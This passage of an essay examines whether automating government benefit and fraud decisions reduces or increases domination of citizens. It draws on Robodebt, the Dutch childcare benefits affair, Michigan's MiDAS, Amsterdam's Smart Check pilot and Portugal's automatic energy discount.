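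At one agency that awarded student grants, officials had enormous leeway, and their ministry long regarded a grant as more a favour than a right. Officials guessed at the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at an application only if the student objected. Later the agency began to take its data directly from applicants and other public bodies, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear. Bovens and Zouridis call the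 middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the last a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff maintain the system and never handle a case.

A Dutch police officer could once let a speeding driver off with a warning. If a driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor and then a judge looked at the circumstances. From 1990 a standard administrative penalty replaced most of this. A camera photographed the number plate, and a central office sent out a fixed fine. Drivers no longer had to make a good impression on a police officer, but the new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing.

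By the standard of the argument from discretion, both changes were gains, because students no longer had to worry about which official was judging them. But Bovens and Zouridis found that system designers, legal staff and IT experts now made the choices that remained, such as how the software should define its terms, how to interpret vague words in the statute and which databases to connect. For example, the designers of the student system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in their own way, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard designers as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. They add that the problem has changed in kind. Courts are used to deciding whether an official has misapplied a rule, which is a question of legality, but a designer in effect writes the rule, and who may do that is a question of political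 control.

They limit their claims to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an "if this, then that" structure. Laws that only list interests for officials to weigh are much harder for designers to translate into code. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) observes that front-line agencies face a dilemma between rules and looser standards like these, partly because public policies have ambiguous and conflicting goals. Officials can resolve such conflicts case by case, while designers have to resolve them once for everybody. Sparks and Jayaram's opening example is among the hardest to automate because reasonable suspicion is a standard. Somebody would first have to replace the phrase with a list of conditions or a statistical score, and so decide what counts as suspicious on every street.

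Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to Dutch agencies and found that the shift had gone further. In 2014 a computer decided 77 per cent of child benefit cases. It also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, but the software selected most of those cases. Data analysts now held discretion alongside the system designers, and searched the records for patterns that might indicate fraud or suggest ways to steer people's behaviour. At the fines agency, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and could propose new applications of their own to management.

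However, Zouridis and his co-authors report research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in system-level bureaucracies kept some freedom to interpret and choose, and that computers had merely hidden it. Staff can shape the result through the data they enter. Where this happens, the claimant depends on both the person who enters the data and the people who designed the form, so automation has not replaced one power with the other.

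A defender of the agencies could also point out that software engineers still formally answer to ministers and senior managers, who must approve every new application or link between databases. Zouridis and colleagues accept this. But a minister can control only what she can find out about, and even IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules in the child benefit and tax systems, because staff had been adding to old programs for years. Managers could also reject the developers' proposals, but they were choosing among ideas the developers had brought, and Pettit counts control of an agenda as one way an agent can remove another's options.

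### Choices that look technical

Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with a statistical model that scores each claim and rejects those that score badly. Nobody in the office decides individual claims any more, but somebody has to make at least four decisions before the model can run.

The first choice is the target variable, which is what the model tries to predict. A "bad claim" could mean one that ended in a fraud conviction, or one that the office later found it had overpaid, possibly through its own mistake. The second is the training data. A model trained on the old caseworkers' decisions will reproduce whatever was common in them, including the habits of the harshest caseworkers. The third is the threshold, the score at which a claim fails. The fourth is the default, which determines what happens when information is missing. The office could pay, refuse or have a person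 review the claim, and for someone with disorganized paperwork this choice may matter more than the other three together.

All four are decisions about who gets money, though they may look like engineering to the people who make them, who often do not work for the government. *Procurement as Policy* (2019), by the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, examines this problem in American agencies' acquisition of machine-learning systems. When an agency makes a rule, administrative law generally requires it to publish a proposal, hear objections and give reasons. When it buys software, it instead follows purchasing rules, which cover matters such as price and fair treatment of bidders. If the software embodies a policy, the agency has adopted that policy without the procedure that would have let the public see and dispute it.

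A vendor's influence may also extend well beyond one office. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) gives the example of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Previously, an individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. Northpointe's chief executive gained another way to do so, because the company had to choose what counted as a fair score. It might require that a given score indicate the same risk in every racial group, or that false alarms be equally common in every group, and these two requirements can conflict. Its choice affected thousands of cases. Judges still made the final decisions, so the company influenced bail without controlling it, but voters had not authorized that influence.

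Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that those who develop and deploy AI systems dominate the citizens subject to them. Her subject is AI in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, on which people depend for their basic liberties. Developers and deployers hold most of the power over how these systems work, and citizens cannot force them to listen. Maas does not think explanations would solve this. A dictator might tell his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them, and they would understand him better without gaining any control over him. Inviting citizens to help with the design is not enough either, since developers can ignore what they say. Participation needs what she calls "teeth", meaning legal rights that citizens can use to make developers include their input.

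The example of the dictator shows why publishing the threshold would not by itself free the benefits office's claimants. But Maas treats developers and deployers together, and in government they answer to different people. The office that deploys a model answers to a minister and perhaps to a parliament. The vendor answers to the office under a contract, and to citizens only through the office. If the contract lets the vendor change the model without the office's consent, claimants are subject to a company that their representatives cannot readily direct. Most of the vendor's power returns to the office if officials who understand the changes must approve each one, but claimants' protection then depends on who checks the office.

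### One hundred caseworkers and one threshold

An invented example helps show what claimants gain and lose when a benefits office automates its decisions. Before automation, the office had 100 caseworkers, who each decided 200 claims a year. The office assigned claims at random. Half the caseworkers were lenient and refused 5 per cent of their claims, while the other half were strict and refused 15 per cent. Each year, the lenient caseworkers refused 500 claims and the strict ones 1,500, for a total of 2,000 refusals out of 20,000 claims.

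Suppose that the strict caseworkers refused every claim a lenient one would have refused, plus some others. Then 1,000 of the 20,000 claims would have failed whoever read them. Another 2,000 were doubtful, meaning that a strict caseworker would refuse them and a lenient one would approve them. Half of the doubtful claims went to strict caseworkers, so 1,000 people lost their money because of which caseworker they happened to get.

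The office now installs a model that refuses 10 per cent of claims. As before, 2,000 claims fail, but the outcome for doubtful claimants no longer depends on which caseworker handles their claim, because the model ranks them all by one criterion. The criterion may be poor, but no claimant has reason to flatter a caseworker or to fear having annoyed one. Sparks and Jayaram promise this gain, and it is real even though no more people receive a benefit.

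Then the government wants to save money, so a manager raises the refusal rate to 12 per cent. That one change makes the model refuse 2,400 claims, 400 more than before. In the old office, a single caseworker who turned from lenient to strict could refuse at most 20 more. For the office to refuse 400 more, the caseworkers would have had to refuse an average of four more each. The manager could have told them to, but some would have argued, some would have ignored her and some might have gone to a newspaper.

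Lazar's essay distinguishes the *degree* of a power, which is how much its holder can do to a person, from its *scope*, which is how much of that person's life it covers, and its *concentration*, which is how many people it reaches. The scope is the same in both offices, since only benefits are at stake. The concentration has risen a hundredfold, because a caseworker had power over 200 people and the manager has power over 20,000. The degree may have fallen. A caseworker who disliked a claimant could refuse only that claimant, whereas the manager can reach her only by moving the threshold, which also affects everyone with a similar score. That protection lasts only as long as the threshold is the same for everyone. If the software accepts a separate threshold for each district, or a list of named exceptions, the manager can single out any of the 20,000 people, as the caseworker could with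 200.

A republican might ask why concentration should matter, since each of the 20,000 claimants was subject to one unchecked person before and is subject to one now. Lazar holds that power is more worrying when it is more concentrated, other things being equal, and he notes that small effects on many people can add up to a large one, as when somebody shifts every voter's opinion slightly in a close election. Concentration may also matter because the old manager needed the caseworkers and they could refuse her, a check that the model removed along with their power over claimants. Kolodny's followers could add that the new manager stands higher above the claimants than any caseworker did.

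When automation moves power from 100 caseworkers to one manager who sets a threshold, that power becomes easier to supervise, but also more dangerous if nobody supervises it. A newspaper can print the threshold, and a parliamentary committee can ask a minister why it went up. Nobody could have summoned the stricter caseworkers to explain their severity, which they may not have recognised themselves.

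The same trade-off applies to mistakes. Suppose that 300 of the claimants do seasonal work, and the model wrongly classifies the gaps in their earnings as undeclared income. It rejects all 300, and would reject them again if they reapplied. If one caseworker in ten made that error instead, about 30 of them would be refused, and most of those 30 would get a caseworker who understood their situation when they reapplied. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports a related contrast from work by Alkhatib and Bernstein, who found that an official can reconsider when she meets a novel case, whereas an algorithm adjusts only after it has been trained on new data.

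Lazar refers here to the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) that an arbitrary decision by one algorithm does not necessarily wrong anyone, since people make arbitrary decisions all the time and those who lose can usually try elsewhere. They see a moral problem when the same arbitrary rule, or many copies of it, shuts the same people out of a wide range of opportunities. By "arbitrary" they mean roughly "without good reason", which is not Pettit's sense. People refused a benefit may have nowhere else to apply, since a country usually has one office that pays it. One office's mistake may also spread to other offices through shared data. In the Netherlands, child benefit decisions fed into a means-tested supplement, and the tax authority's figure for a person's income went to many other agencies.

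A single correction can fix a uniform error for everybody. The court rejected a reading of the travel rules that the designers had applied across the whole student grant system, whereas the 30 victims of careless caseworkers would each have had to discover and prove their own case. But past decisions also need correcting, and Zouridis and colleagues found that the Dutch systems had trouble applying corrections retroactively. Once the software had recorded a decision as a code, nobody could delete it, and staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

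### Rules that one office can rewrite

Sparks and Jayaram's comparison of automation with rule by law is an argument against all of this, since people under rule by law can at least plan their lives around fixed public rules.

Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a summary of her own book, uses "rule by law" to mean a condition in which law still operates but no longer protects people from power. She thinks governments should fear this condition. They can reach it by applying laws rigidly without regard to their purpose, or by deliberately using laws to dismantle the checks on themselves. She argues that automation makes both easier.

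Smuha traces the danger to five tendencies. Agencies come to value efficiency above rights and fair administration. Influence passes from civil servants, whose professional rules bind them to the public interest, to the people who write the software, which she calls "rule of coders". Law that was open to interpretation becomes narrow and literal. Courts and parliaments find it harder to see what the executive is doing. The whole legal system comes to depend on infrastructure whose settings somebody can change in a few clicks without anyone noticing. She stresses that this is a worst case and that many uses of automation will not lead to it.

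Her last point is the strongest objection to the argument from rule by law. Legislation is usually public and reasonably stable, partly because changing a statute is slow and people have to hear about the change before they can obey it. A new threshold can take effect without being announced. If the manager raises it one evening, the model will refuse more people the next day, and none of them could have planned for it. Software also weakens the distinction between a general rule and a decision about one person, because a rule with enough conditions may fit exactly one claimant while still looking general.

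Smuha also regards the discretion of front-line officials as a protection, because they can soften a rule where it would do harm that its makers never intended. Republicans cannot adopt this argument unchanged, because an official who may soften a rule may also decline to, which leaves the claimant dependent on the official's goodwill, like the slave of a kindly master. They can instead value officials for their number, since a government that needs thousands of people to carry out a policy risks many of them refusing. Citizens do not control this check, however, and officials could also use it to obstruct a generous reform that people had voted for. It is a poor safeguard, but a state that removes it without replacing it makes the people at the top more powerful. Smuha adds that even a well-meaning government that builds such an automated system leaves it to its successors.

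A manager who sets the threshold at which a model refuses claims is, in a plain sense, governing. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that constitute an institution or community. Lazar writes mainly about online platforms and expressly excludes models that merely inform judges and agencies, but the definition fits an office whose model refuses claims by itself. On Lazar's view, anyone who governs has to answer three questions: what the power is for, how its holder uses it and who holds it. Good results bear only on the first, so a refusal rate of 12 per cent might be exactly right for the budget and still be objectionable because the manager followed no procedure, or because an engineer at the vendor chose it.

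Lazar reaches this conclusion without republican premises. He thinks nobody can eliminate the possibility of interference, and prefers to define freedom as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He adds equality and collective self-government as separate values. A follower of Berlin who has no objection to the kindly master could therefore still object to the manager because unchecked control over 20,000 people puts all of them at risk.

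### When the trade lowers domination

Automation reduces domination when the people who control the rules face better checks than the caseworkers did, and increases it when they face worse ones. The amount of discretion caseworkers lose is therefore a bad measure of the change, because it doesn't account for the power of the people who control the rules or the checks on them.

Automation can reduce domination even if it raises the refusal rate. Suppose an office's caseworkers answer to nobody in practice, because appeals take years and supervisors sign whatever reaches them. The government then replaces the caseworkers with a model whose threshold is set in a published regulation. The threshold is the same for everyone, only parliament can change it, and a tribunal can strike down the rule as well as correct mistakes in applying it. Claimants who were at the mercy of whichever caseworker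 they got are now subject to a rule that they can help to change and that nobody in the office can quietly turn against them.

In a different office, caseworkers had discretion, but a tribunal heard appeals within weeks and readily reversed bad decisions. The caseworkers' power was therefore already fairly harmless on most of Pettit's conditions. The model that replaced their discretion is consistent and perhaps more accurate, but the director may change its threshold without telling anyone, and the tribunal can review only whether the software applied the threshold correctly. Claimants are more dominated than before, even if the director never changes the threshold, because no one checks the director's power as the tribunal checked the caseworkers'.

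Many real offices probably fall between these two, with automation reducing the power of counter staff over citizens but increasing the power of people above them. That increase can be hard to detect. Suppose the regulation sets the threshold, as in the better office, and the model refuses the 10 per cent of claims that score worst. The vendor retrains the model every three months on new data. The office still refuses 2,000 claims a year, so the published figures don't change. But each update reorders the scores, and the model then refuses some people in April who would have received a benefit in March. The vendor therefore has a large influence on whose claims fail, even though parliament controls how many do.

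## What happened when governments automated decisions about citizens?

The benefits offices in the last few examples were invented, so they show only what automation could do. To judge real systems, we can ask whose will set the terms, what formal check on that will existed, and whether the check worked. Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan all used automated systems in campaigns that wrongly demanded money from many people. Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system and abandoned it after a pilot. Portugal used similar methods to give people money they had not asked for.

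### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefit amounts depended on each claimant's fortnightly income, which claimants reported themselves. The department also had income figures from the tax office, but these covered longer periods, typically a year.

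*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure. The system divided a person's earnings for the year equally among the fortnights and compared this average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked her to show that she had not under-reported. If she failed to, it demanded back the benefit she would not have received on the higher income.

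Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing in the second half. She claims benefit only while she is out of work and correctly reports an income of zero. The system divides her annual income of 13,000 dollars by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned 500 dollars in each. She therefore seems to have hidden 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job. If, for simplicity, each dollar of income reduces the benefit by 40 cents, the department concludes that it overpaid her by 200 dollars a fortnight and asks her to repay 2,600 dollars, although she owes nothing.

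The tax office's figure and the division in this example are both correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that she earned at a steady rate. It would have been accurate for someone who earned 500 dollars every fortnight, but such people were rare among claimants. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the period and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many people were also on benefits for only part of a year.

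Averaging was sometimes lawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the royal commission into Robodebt, explains that officials had seldom used it before the scheme, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income was regular. Robodebt applied it without either. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving a first settlement with the victims, Murphy (2021) declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied on averaged tax data alone, with nothing to suggest that the person's earnings were constant.

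The government had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent differed. Some of the differences may have been small, and some people really had received too much, but a debt based only on averaging was unlawful even if the amount was right. Murphy put the total of unlawful debts at at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each.

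### Who could have stopped Robodebt

The idea came from officials in the department's compliance branch, who were under pressure to produce savings. Their new minister for social services had told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In late 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the royal commission's findings, Human Services responded by removing references to averaging from the proposal. The version sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 said that officials would assess income as before.

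A small group of officials, together with ministers who wanted the money, therefore set the rule. Cabinet members who had not followed the drafting were likely to misunderstand what they were approving. The rule contradicted the fortnightly test that citizens' representatives in Parliament had enacted and never replaced, so citizens had not handed the decision to officials through a legitimate process that they might later regret.

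The scheme had plenty of formal checks. A recipient could answer the department's letter, but the scheme covered earnings as far back as 2010–11, and she might no longer have payslips from then. If she could not explain the discrepancy, the department treated it as a debt. Murphy pointed out that many recipients were marginalised or vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge a government with far more information and resources.

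She could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. The tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) records that the government continued the scheme. A successful appeal protected only the person who brought it, and the program kept sending the same demand to everyone else. A Dutch court had earlier corrected the travel rules for a whole student grant system with one ruling, but the Australian tribunal had no practical power to stop the department from using averaging.

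To address this failure, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with important legal conclusions, and that the benefits agency bring such rulings to its senior officials' attention.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry on his own initiative in early 2017, after newspapers reported that the debts were often wrong. That April he concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. An investigator who relies on an agency for documents is a weak check if the agency is willing to withhold them.

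The scheme ended soon after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. This advice came nearly five years after the first legal warning. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and refunded the money.

In 2021 the government agreed to pay 112 million dollars in compensation without admitting liability. Murphy saw little evidence at the time that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants sought to reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach, who called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", set aside the old settlement and approved a further 475 million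 dollars in compensation.

Under the new settlement, people who repaid money they did not owe can claim 1,750 dollars without evidence of loss. Some others can claim 1,000 dollars if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants may instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to 50,000 dollars for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives and partners can claim for such an illness if a debt materially contributed to the recipient's death. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered, fewer than a third of those who received unlawful demands. The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

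No court has decided whether anyone committed misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or did not care whether it was. The settlement ended that claim before trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It did not refer either person for prosecution because important admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal court.

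### If the sums had been right

Robodebt caused harm through error. If the tax office had supplied fortnightly earnings, the woman who lost her job would never have received a demand. But better data would not have answered a republican's complaint, which would apply even if she had owed the money.

Some people in the class action owed at least as much as the government had already taken, even when officials recalculated their debts by a lawful method. Robodebt may have cost them little or nothing. But they were still exposed to officials who could demand money by a method of their own choosing, require recipients to disprove the debt, and carry on after losing at a tribunal. On Pettit's definition, that power dominated them as much as it dominated people who owed nothing.

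If the department had made the same mistake in good faith, and the tribunal's first ruling had forced it to withdraw every averaged debt within a month, thousands of people would still have received a frightening letter, and some would have paid money they did not owe. The state should compensate them for that serious harm. But the officials would have had much less power to interfere at will, because an independent tribunal was able to stop them.

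Robodebt does not refute Sparks and Jayaram's defence of automation, but it offers little support for it. They recommended systems whose criteria citizens could contest and whose purposes came from the people's representatives, and Robodebt met neither condition. It did remove discretion, as they wanted, but in this case discretion had protected people, because staff would ask whether a person's income was regular before averaging it.

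### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The harshest part of the Dutch childcare benefit system was a rule that officials could apply without a computer. The tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare in advance, and a 2005 statute allowed it to recover the money from those who turned out not to qualify. Officials read the statute as all-or-nothing, so a parent who received 10,000 euros for a year but could not prove that she had paid the last 200 euros of her own share of the fees would have to repay the full 10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading for years, until October 2019.

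From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to help choose which parents to check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, and those with the highest scores went to an official. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why an application had a high score. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

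This affair is hard to sum up with an error rate like those for Robodebt or MiDAS, because the model only selected parents for checking, and whether a selection was a mistake depends on one's view of the rule that was then applied. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Smuha treats the affair as a case of negligence, in which automation extended the reach of a policy that was already too legalistic and so compounded its injustice.

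That diagnosis implies that making such systems more accurate would not be enough to fix them. A perfect model would have identified every parent with a missing receipt, and officials would then have demanded that each one repay the whole year's allowance. Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but the debts would still have been disproportionate.

It is harder to say here than in Australia whose will determined the terms. Parliament had passed a strict statute, and after newspapers reported organised benefit fraud in 2013, politicians of several parties called for tougher enforcement. The policy therefore arguably had some democratic support. But a majority's wish for severity is not enough for equal control, particularly if the severity falls mainly on people with little influence over that majority. Many of the victims were parents with low incomes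 and foreign backgrounds. The tax authority also chose to use nationality in the model, which voters had not asked for.

Parents could object to a decision and then go to court, but this check failed because the judges had adopted the same interpretation as the officials. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of families in 2017, but his recommendations were not binding. Persistent journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the wider practice. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised each victim at least 30,000 euros, but in 2025 it was still assessing claims for further losses.

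While the affair was unfolding, a Dutch court stopped a different system, SyRI, which combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 the Hague District Court held that SyRI violated the right to private and family life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports that commentators called the ruling pioneering because no court anywhere had previously stopped such a system for violating human rights. The court objected to the law behind SyRI, so its decision protected everyone the system might have examined, whereas parents who went to court over childcare benefits could usually contest only what they themselves owed.

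### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than the Dutch model because it decided cases. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced it in October 2013, after paying private contractors to help build it. The program compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with about ten days to reply. If the claimant did not reply, or gave certain answers, the program could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the file.

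One of MiDAS's methods, similar to Robodebt's, was to spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. A man who earned 5,200 dollars in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, and then lost his job, appeared to have earned 400 dollars every week. If he truthfully reported no earnings for the later weeks, the program could treat his report as a lie. Robodebt would have sent him a debt notice, but MiDAS could also add an accusation of fraud. State law allowed a fraud penalty of four times the money in dispute, which the agency could take from his wages and tax refunds.

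The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the program had made without staff involvement, and found that about 93 per cent were wrong. Estimates of how many people the agency falsely accused in these years, including in cases that staff had handled, run to about 40,000. An error rate this high is unusual even among failed systems. The program erred so often partly because fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is poor evidence of intent.

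The legislature had set the penalties, but the agency's managers and contractors chose the conditions that triggered them. The claimant had a formal right to notice and appeal, but the questionnaire often went to an online account that she had stopped using when she found work. She might first learn of the accusation when the state took her tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed. Workers and their lawyers sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year.

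The state resisted liability for much longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. Michigan agreed later that year to settle the case for 20 million dollars. The ruling also matters because a government that only has to return what it took has little financial reason to check its systems before using them.

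Accuracy would have helped Michigan's claimants more than it would have helped the Dutch parents. Penalizing deliberate fraud is defensible, and most of the harm in Michigan came from penalizing innocent people. But even a perfectly accurate program would have let the agency punish a claimant before she knew of the charge. She would also have depended on the people who configured the program to keep it accurate.

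### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare affair when it began work on Smart Check, a model for selecting which social assistance applications needed a closer look. Dutch municipalities pay this benefit under a national law, the Participation Act, and have to verify that applicants are entitled to it. The city wanted to make the selection fairer. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of reporting by the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the main aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

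The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims among the model's sources. The model was trained on past cases to find features that tended to occur in applications that needed investigation. A high score marked an application as worth investigating. An employee of the city's enforcement department then checked it, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of the systems that government bodies use. Although the score could not disqualify anyone from a benefit, it could expose an applicant to an intrusive inquiry while she waited for money.

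The city tested whether the model's mistakes fell evenly on different groups. For example, if the model flagged 20 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men, all fully entitled to assistance, it would wrongly flag women twice as often as men. An early version of Smart Check wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. In response, the developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the revised version did better in tests.

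In 2023 the city piloted the revised model on real applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that biases appeared again, including one against women. Journalists for *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* later obtained the model and the pilot's data from the city. Their summary on the Pulitzer Center's website describes a system that was still neither fair nor effective. A correction that works on old cases may fail on new ones because the applicants have changed or because the old records were a poor guide. The pilot covered only one city for a few months, so it cannot show that all such models must fail.

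The alderman responsible decided to stop. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, two parties on the city council asked for an extra technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found, and the council then agreed with him on 17 April 2024. Elected politicians had asked for evidence and acted on it before the city used the system at scale. By contrast, Robodebt, MiDAS and the childcare affair each harmed thousands of people before the authorities changed course.

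However, the people whom Smart Check scored did not control the check that worked. Amsterdam has a Participation Council, which represents people on benefits and advises the city. Its members objected to the project itself, not just to unequal error rates, because they thought the city was treating people who needed help as suspects. A better bias test could not answer that objection, since the city could still treat people as suspects if the model's error rates were equal across groups. The council could advise against the project but could not veto it, and the city went ahead with the pilot. Maas would say that the council could participate but lacked the power to enforce its objections.

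Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, describing citizen participation as crucial to the model's development. Both views may be accurate, because people can influence many features of a system and still have no power to refuse it. If the pilot had gone well, the city could have adopted Smart Check over the Participation Council's objection, although voters could have punished the politicians later.

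It is also unclear how much freedom the city's clients gained when Smart Check ended. Applicants were spared one flawed method of selection, but the city kept the same power to investigate them. Someone still has to choose which applications to investigate, and an official's hunch is harder to test for bias than a model's score.

### Benefits that arrive without a claim

Governments used all these systems to look for people who were receiving too much, but they can also use the same kind of data to look for those receiving too little.

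Portugal introduced a discount on electricity bills for poor households in 2010. At first people had to apply to their supplier, and by early 2016 fewer than 200,000 households received it. Some who qualified had never heard of the discount, and others may have been put off by the paperwork or the embarrassment of asking. A budget law passed in 2016 made the award automatic. A government directorate now compares the suppliers' customer lists with tax and social security records. If a customer receives a qualifying benefit or has a low enough income, the supplier has to apply the discount. Within months of the change, more than 600,000 households were getting it.

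Nobody in those households had to persuade a clerk to get the discount, which is the benefit Sparks and Jayaram had in mind. Their argument is most convincing here because the rule is simple and the legislature enacted it. Families who receive the discount as a right also do not have to feel grateful to the supplier or the official.

Awarding the discount automatically also produces errors. The discount is tied to an electricity contract, so a tenant whose landlord holds the contract gets nothing, however poor she is. She may not realise she has missed anything, in which case she will not appeal. The increase in take-up is therefore weak evidence of whether the check on mistakes works, though it is good evidence that automation helped claimants in general.

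As with the kindly master, even a generous result would leave these families dominated if a minister could withdraw the discount at will. They are protected because the conditions are set in a law that the minister cannot change alone and that a household can ask a court to enforce.

Portugal's system differs little from Robodebt technically. Both match tax records with other files, and both act if the citizen does nothing. Australians who did not respond were given a debt, while people in Portugal who do not respond receive a discount. People who are ill, overworked or bad with paperwork are the least likely to answer official letters, so when a government decides what happens to those who don't reply, it also decides who pays for its mistakes. Michigan made the same choice as Australia, with heavier penalties.

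Granting a benefit by default can still harm people later. The Dutch childcare allowance also reached parents quickly, on the basis of estimates, and the disaster came when the authority asked for the money back. A discount on this month's bill carries less of that risk than an advance for a whole year, provided the government does not reclaim discounts it awarded by mistake.

### What the scandals leave out

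Robodebt, MiDAS and the childcare affair are famous because they went badly, so they don't show that automated government usually fails. Suppose a government runs 200 automated systems and four of them cause scandals. Someone who studies only those four will learn a good deal about how systems fail, but not how often. Some of the other 196 probably work well, and others may have faults that nobody has found.

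Australian officials miscalculated welfare debts for decades before the fault came to light. Until December 2020, when they reviewed a claimant's past earnings and could not tell exactly when she had earned a wage, they often spread it across two or more benefit fortnights. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for the Australian parliament, explains that the law did not permit this "income apportionment" either. In his example, a casual worker who should have received 526.50 dollars over two fortnights appears to have been entitled to only 463.80, and so owes a debt of 62.70 dollars. The practice goes back more than 30 years and may have affected 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people, over six times as many people as Robodebt.

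Apportionment never became a comparable scandal, perhaps because the individual amounts were often small and no single program or minister was behind it. Officials told parliament that they could not work out when or why the practice had begun. It may therefore be impossible to say whose will set the terms, although the agency clearly had the power to keep applying them. In August 2025 the government announced that people with affected debts from 2003 to 2020 could apply for up to 600 dollars each, and announced a law to give the old practice "legal clarity". No claimant has the state's power to retroactively legalize its own unlawful conduct, and whether that power is arbitrary depends on how well parliament and the courts control it.

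This discovery also complicates the error rate for Robodebt. The department's 2014 analysis compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually. But staff may well have used apportionment in some of those calculations, so the standard of comparison was unreliable. Averaging was still a bad method, since it attributed income to a woman who had no job, but how much worse it was than the officials it replaced is less certain than the 95 per cent figure suggests. Inquiries into other systems seldom measured human error as carefully as automated error.

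Selection also distorts the picture of what goes wrong inside governments. Vinge and Fjaestad argue that most AI scandals were caused mainly by institutions that were unprepared or failed in their democratic responsibilities, rather than by technology. Robodebt fits this account, since its calculation needed only division. But inquiries can summon officials and read their emails, so they tend to find the faults that these powers reveal. A subtle fault in a statistical model might never come before an inquiry, because the people it disadvantages cannot tell that they have been treated differently from anyone else.

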